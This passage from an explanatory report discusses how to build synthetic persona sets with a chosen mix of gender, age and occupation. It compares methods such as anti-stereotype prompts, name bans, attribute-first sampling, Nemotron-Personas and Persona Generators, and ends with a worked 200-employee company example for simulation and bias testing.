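Where models are nearly tied, a much smaller effect would be enough to change their order. In one setting of CRMArena-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 33.1% and Llama 4 Maverick 32.6%, but each score has a margin of error of about two points, so their order was already uncertain. A difference of five or ten points between models is unlikely to come from the gender mix alone, unless the task asks the models to judge people.

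## What mix should a persona set have, and which methods achieve it?

The right mix depends on what the personas are for. A simulated labour market should match the real one, while a test for discrimination needs equal numbers of women and men in each job. The most reliable way to reach either target is to have a program draw each persona's job, gender and age together before a language model writes the description. This controls the mix, but the model may still describe men and women in different words.

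### Four targets

| Target | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Match the workforce | Simulating a population | Copies the effects of past discrimination and leaves few people in rare groups |
| Even split in every job | Testing for discrimination | Misstates who does which job |
| Wide coverage of unusual people | Stress-testing a product | Averages over the set don't describe real users |
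| Deliberate counter-stereotypes | Writing fiction | Can turn into a new stereotype |

The main objection to matching personas to the workforce is that it preserves the effects of past discrimination. In *Tag-First*, Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez (2025) warn that personas derived from existing data can inherit and even amplify historical inequities.

But departing from workforce statistics can hide inequality. Suppose a simulation has two jobs with 100 workers each. One pays $120,000 and is 20% women, and the other pays $80,000 and is 80% women. Men earn $112,000 on average and women $88,000. With an even split in both jobs, men and women each average $100,000, so the pay gap disappears even though no employer has changed its pay or hiring.

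The argument for matching real proportions is convincing for simulations, which are meant to describe the labour market as it is. It is much weaker for careers leaflets or training data, which rarely need to match it. To study change, researchers can also run a simulation twice, once with 20% women in a job and once with 40%.

The creators of a persona set should state their target mix in advance, because readers can't infer it from the finished set. A surplus of women in mostly male jobs could be a deliberate correction or a failure to reproduce the data. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, therefore treats such a surplus as evidence about accuracy and doesn't judge whether it is fair.

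An even split is best for detecting discrimination because it gives the most precise comparison. If 5% of 200 firefighter personas are women, a researcher compares 10 women with 190 men, and the margin of error for the gap between them is about 2.3 times as wide as with 100 of each. The split has to be even within each job, not just overall.

A researcher can also generate an evenly split set and later reweight it to match the workforce. For example, weighting 100 female and 100 male firefighter personas to represent 5% and 95% of the occupation gives an average about as precise as one from 110 unweighted personas. That loss of precision is often acceptable, so an even split is a sensible choice when the same personas will serve several purposes.

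The case for wide coverage comes from product testing. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persona Generators* that rare users often cause the critical failures and that a set matched to the population contains too few of them. If 2% of customers can order only by landline, 25 personas drawn at random will include none of them about 60% of the time. But a set full of unusual people can't show how common a problem is.

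Fiction often has no distribution to match, because a story may need only one engineer. A counter-stereotypical character can make the story less predictable, but a rule that every engineer must be a woman is still modal generation, with the genders reversed. Someone producing thousands of stories would do better to draw each character's gender at random, with whatever odds they want. Random assignment is also better for discrimination tests, because making every engineer a woman would confound gender with job as thoroughly as making every engineer a man.

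### Asking for no stereotypes

The simplest method is to tell the model to avoid stereotypes. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, gave four models 400 first names from 20 ethnicities, half of them women's names. The prompt asked for a character profile for each name and told the model to avoid stereotypes and clichés and to treat all names equally. Each model wrote 1,200 profiles, three per name.

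The researchers then trained a classifier on 70% of the profiles and used it to predict the gender of the rest from fields such as hobbies, occupation and build. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% |

These figures overstate the stereotyping. Height and build were among the most useful clues to gender, and men are taller on average, so even a realistic set of profiles would score well above 50%. The experiment also did not test the prompt without the instruction to avoid stereotypes. It therefore shows that the instruction did not make men's and women's profiles alike, but not whether it reduced stereotyping slightly, had no effect or increased it.

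Newer tests of similar instructions are also discouraging, though none repeats this one for gender and jobs. Mozo Quesada and colleagues told 20 models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to avoid clichéd names. The chance that two characters from the same model shared a name rose by 1.1 percentage points from an average of 7.3%, which could be random variation. Names became more repetitive in 13 of the 20 models. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, all 12 models gave men and women different jobs even though the prompt asked for "diverse" profiles.

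One reason may be that variety depends on the whole set, while each request produces only one or a few personas. The model can't tell from an instruction to be diverse whether the next engineer should be a woman, but a program that keeps count of the personas can specify this.

### Banning favourite names

Banning particular names is more specific than giving a general instruction. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its own 20 most common names and told it not to use them. The models were writing stories around five pictograms, so the results are about fictional characters in general, not workers.

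The ban considerably reduced the chance that two characters shared a name, to about 1.6% averaged over 19 models. Most of the remaining repetition came from names that models started overusing after the ban. For example, Gemma 3 used Hemlock 44 times. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times, and its repetition nearly tripled.

The new names were also less realistic. The researchers checked first names against official name registers, such as the US Social Security list for English.

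| Method | Real first names, English | Real first names, German |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.2% | 42.7% |
| Ban on the top 20 names | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Speculative naming, strict version | 43.7% | 41.9% |

Speculative naming is the researchers' own method. The model first writes the story with placeholders for the characters. It then proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each. A program scores every name by how often the model has used it, chooses a set, fills in the placeholders and updates its counts. In the basic version, the weight of set $i$ is

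$$w_i = \hat{p}_i \, e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the stated probability, $s_i$ is the combined score of the names and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 10$, a set with a stated probability of 40% and a score of 0.2 has a weight of 0.054. A set of unused names with a stated probability of 10% has a weight of 0.1, so the program is nearly twice as likely to choose it.

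The strict version takes the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%. It cut the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4% but used 3.3 times as many tokens. Most of this reduction doesn't depend on the penalty, because the same procedure with $\lambda = 0$ reduced repetition by 89%. In a small blind comparison, readers preferred the strict version's names in six of the eight pairs where they made a choice, but eight pairs are too few to show a real preference.

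More varied names don't produce a better gender mix. Claude's plumbers had 46 different names, all of them men's. Banning common names can also change the mix by accident. Suppose three women's names account for 60% of a model's personas and the other 40% are half women and half men, so women are 80% of the total. If the three names are banned and the rest keep their proportions, women fall to 50%, which is an improvement for some jobs but not others.

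### Drawing the attributes first

Attribute-first sampling takes the choice of gender, age and job away from the model. The tool that Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues built works in four steps:

1. The user writes a configuration file that lists the attributes, their possible values and the probability of each value.
2. A program draws a set of tags for each persona, such as "female", "22" and "research assistant".
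3. A language model checks the tags for contradictions, and the tool discards any persona that fails.
4. A language model writes a description from the tags. Another check discards the persona unless the text states or implies at least 90% of them.

The user also has to decide on a share for non-binary people.

Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues generated 1,000 personas with a balanced distribution of gender and counted the adjectives in the descriptions.

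| Adjective | Uses for men | Uses for women |
|---|---|---|
| resilient | 45 | 110 |
| dynamic | 151 | 297 |
| strong | 114 | 167 |
| vibrant | 295 | 396 |
| physical | 109 | 92 |
| financial | 75 | 46 |

They call the differences marginal because none exceeds about two percentage points of the adjectives they counted. That measure makes a difference in any single word look small. Relative to the total for each gender, "resilient" is more than twice as common for women, and the gap is too large to be chance.

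Some of the other differences may come from the tags. "Hispanic" appears 102 times for men and 75 times for women, probably because the random draw made more of the men Hispanic. The draw could also have given more men jobs in finance, which would explain the difference in "financial". To separate the model's word choices from chance differences in the tags, a researcher would have to compare men and women whose other tags are identical.

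The researchers suggest pairing "female" more often with finance or coding so that the model describes women differently, but they did not test this. Such pairing would also change the mix of jobs, which may make the set unsuitable if it is meant to match the workforce.

A persona set with equal numbers of men and women could still contain a wider range of men. Gadhia and colleagues fixed the gender in the prompt and measured how much OLMo 3's narratives about the same kind of worker varied in content. The three post-trained versions wrote more varied narratives about men than the base model did, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage of post-training and not significant after the later two.

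The checks in steps 3 and 4 can also weaken control over the mix. The tool asks a model to reject contradictory or highly improbable combinations, and the model might rate a female mechanic as less probable than a male one. Comparing the rejected tags by gender would show whether this happens. Greco and colleagues describe a safer option in NVIDIA's Data Designer, which can enforce some rules while it draws the values. If the program never draws a graduation age above the person's current age, no record has to be discarded for that reason.

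### Attributes that belong together

Drawing each attribute separately creates a different problem, because job, gender and age are linked in real life. *ProfileFoundry*, by Selvam and Ghosh (2026), is a rule-based generator that models only some of these links. Its personas must be at least 21 to have a bachelor's degree and 25 to have a doctorate. Their age and education limit which jobs they can have, and their job limits their salary.

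Sex doesn't affect job or salary in *ProfileFoundry*. Women's share should therefore be about the same in every job, apart from chance and indirect effects of age, and there is no pay gap within jobs. This makes the personas convenient for testing whether a model treats men and women differently, but useless for studying occupational segregation. Selvam and Ghosh say the generator does not aim to reproduce a real population.

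NVIDIA designed Nemotron-Personas, a family of persona sets, to match real populations. It uses a probabilistic graphical model, which specifies how attributes depend on one another. If a job depends on sex and education, for example, the program draws those two first and then draws a job using the probabilities for that combination. For the US set, Greco and colleagues took selected joint distributions from census tables and added name frequencies and personality traits. A language model then expands the result into a profile in one call and writes the personas in a second.

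The US set has one million records and more than 560 occupations. When NVIDIA's researchers used only a language model to generate the population, the model failed to reproduce even the age distribution. The first release had 600,000 personas but only 100,000 records, according to Hugging Face's *Nemotron-Personas*. The six personas from each record share an age and gender, so they don't count as six independent people.

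The quality of such a set depends on which joint distributions its makers include. Bae examined the Korean version, whose documentation says that sex, income, education and field of study influence a person's job independently of one another. The version's totals for age and sex match official statistics almost exactly, but the links between attributes are less accurate. The first, second and fourth rows of the table give Cramér's V, where 0 means no link.

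| Relationship | Nemotron-Personas-Korea | Korean reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and broad occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 |
| Field of study and broad occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 |
| Gap between engineering and humanities graduates in plant and machine jobs | 1.0 points | 14.8 points |
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 |

A user who checked only the totals would miss three errors. In mostly male occupations, women's share is 2.1 to 3.0 times the official figure. The share of young men in the labour force is 16 points too high, and participation at 60 and over is 13 points too low.

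The result for sex and occupation is somewhat uncertain because Bae had to sort 2,120 different job titles into nine official groups, and how some titles are sorted determines whether the set passes the audit's threshold. According to the documentation, sex also influences occupation to some extent, so the missing interactions may not be the only reason for the weak link.

Meyer and Corneil say in *Designing Nemotron-Personas* that the same pipeline, adapted for each region, produced every set in the family. But Bae applied a similar check to six other sets and found that the results varied by country, so they should not all be assumed to share the Korean set's weaknesses. Anyone using the US set for a workplace simulation should first compare its distribution of jobs by gender and age with BLS data.

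### Building personas from real posts

Another approach starts with what real people have written. For *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) used posts from Bluesky, a social network with an open data policy. They sampled roughly 3,000 users from the 650,000 or so who had written 100 to 1,000 posts over two years. They removed names and contact details, then had a language model turn each user's posts into a first-person life story.

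Synthia infers each persona's demographics, including gender and age, from a finished story rather than choosing them. A model reads the story and answers demographic questions about the person several times, which gives a probability for each answer. To simulate a survey, a program matches every real respondent to the persona with the most similar inferred demographics.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared Synthia with Anthology, an earlier method in which a model invents life stories without using posts. They measured how far the simulated answers to two US opinion surveys were from the real answers.

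| Measure (lower is better) | Anthology | Synthia |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real answers, first survey | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Distance from real answers, second survey | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Difference in accuracy between genders | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Life stories that contradict themselves | 63% | 18% |

Both methods are still far from the human reference values of 0.06 and 0.08 for the two surveys. The contradiction rates are approximate because the model that detected contradictions agreed with human judges only 69% of the time.

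The life stories also contain many invented details. In a separate check of 250 personas, the posts supported 58% of the claims when the model had fewer than 20 posts to work from, and 75% when it had more than 200. The remaining claims had no support or contradicted the posts.

Synthia has two weaknesses in representing gender and age by job. Bluesky users are not a random sample of any workforce, and matching can't supply older electricians if hardly any post there. The model that infers users' demographics may also rely on stereotypes. If it labels a female engineer as a man because of how she writes about her work, the final counts will show more gender segregation by job than exists among the actual users. The researchers did not test for this, and the smaller gender gap they report is in opinions, not jobs.

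### Searching for unusual people

Paglieri and colleagues' Persona Generators are programs that produce personas for any situation a user describes. A model first turns the description into a questionnaire with two or three dimensions, such as budget and dietary preferences. The program picks positions spread across these dimensions, and a language model turns each position into a short description and then a full persona. The personas answer the questionnaire, and six metrics measure how widely their answers vary.

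The researchers produced the final programs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits code and keeps the versions that score best. Over 500 rounds, each version generated 25 personas per questionnaire. This took about three days and 25 million calls to a smaller model, but users can now run the finished programs with little compute.

Three tests compared the best program with Nemotron-Personas and with a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the same purpose. One measured how much of the range of 1,000 real people's personality answers each method covered. The other two measured the share of known problems that the personas found in a meal delivery plan and in a plan for moving to London.

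| Method | Range of real personalities covered | Problems found, meal plan | Problems found, London move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Generator | 62.9% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Generator written by Claude | 54.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-Personas | 51.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Name only | 28.1% | 15.7% | 46.9% |

The evolved program's personas found problems such as rental deposits due before the first salary and older customers who needed to order by landline. The program's lead over Claude's generator on the meal plan is within the margin of error. The London test also put Nemotron-Personas at a disadvantage, because the researchers used the US set. "Known problems" are those that at least one method found, so a problem that every method missed doesn't count against any of them.

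Paglieri and colleagues add that users can resample a set with full coverage to match any population, but this works only for attributes the set covers. Their generators spread personas over attitudes and preferences, and the researchers did not report gender or age by job. A set could include every attitude to meal planning and still have only women as nurses. Someone who needs both varied attitudes and a particular mix of gender and age within each job should draw job, gender and age from a table and let the generator vary the rest.

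### A 200-person company

Simulating a US telehealth company with 200 employees requires realistic proportions, while testing whether an AI agent treats the company's male and female staff differently requires an even split. One table can be used for both.

The first step is to choose how many people of each gender and age to put in each role. The shares of women below follow BLS figures, rounded to whole people. The age groups are invented for this example, and real ones would have to come from individual survey records.

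| Role | Women under 35 | Women 35–54 | Women 55+ | Men under 35 | Men 35–54 | Men 55+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 6 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| Nurses | 22 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 80 |
| Physicians | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| HR staff | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 34 | 53 | 22 | 31 | 44 | 16 | 200 |

Women are 109 of the 200 employees, or 54.5%. If a program assigned gender at that rate regardless of role, the company's total would still be right, but there would be about 44 women among the developers instead of 16, and about 44 among the nurses instead of 70.

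Next, a program creates one record for each person in the table. For a single company, filling the cells exactly is best, because random draws can miss the target by a lot in small groups. With 80 developers and a 20% chance that each is a woman, the number of women would usually fall between 9 and 23. Someone simulating hundreds of companies might want that variation, since real companies differ too.

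The program also picks an exact age within each group, a plausible graduation year and a name. It should take names from birth records for the persona's gender and decade of birth, so that the model can't default to a stock name such as Elena Vasquez.

The language model then writes a biography from each record, and the program checks that the name, role, gender and age are unchanged. If a biography fails, the model should rewrite it from the same record so that the mix stays the same.

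Counting genders and ages will catch only copying errors, because the table already fixes those numbers. The audit also has to compare the adjectives, seniority and achievements in the biographies of men and women with the same job. Sixteen female developers are too few for this, because even if "supportive" appeared in half of their biographies and a quarter of the men's, the difference could be chance. Writing ten biographies per record for the audit would make a gap that large easy to detect.

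Last, the researcher tests the agent with counterfactual swaps. Each of the 200 employees gets a copy of the other gender. Every role in the resulting set of 400 personas is exactly half women, while the originals keep their realistic proportions for the simulation. The agent handles the same requests from both versions of each person, and the researcher compares the results role by role.

Roles with the fewest pairs need the most repeated requests. HR has only 20 pairs, so if each pair makes one request, a single changed decision moves the gender gap by five percentage points. Several requests per pair would give a steadier estimate. Another set of copies, with different birth years but matched work histories, would test the effect of age.
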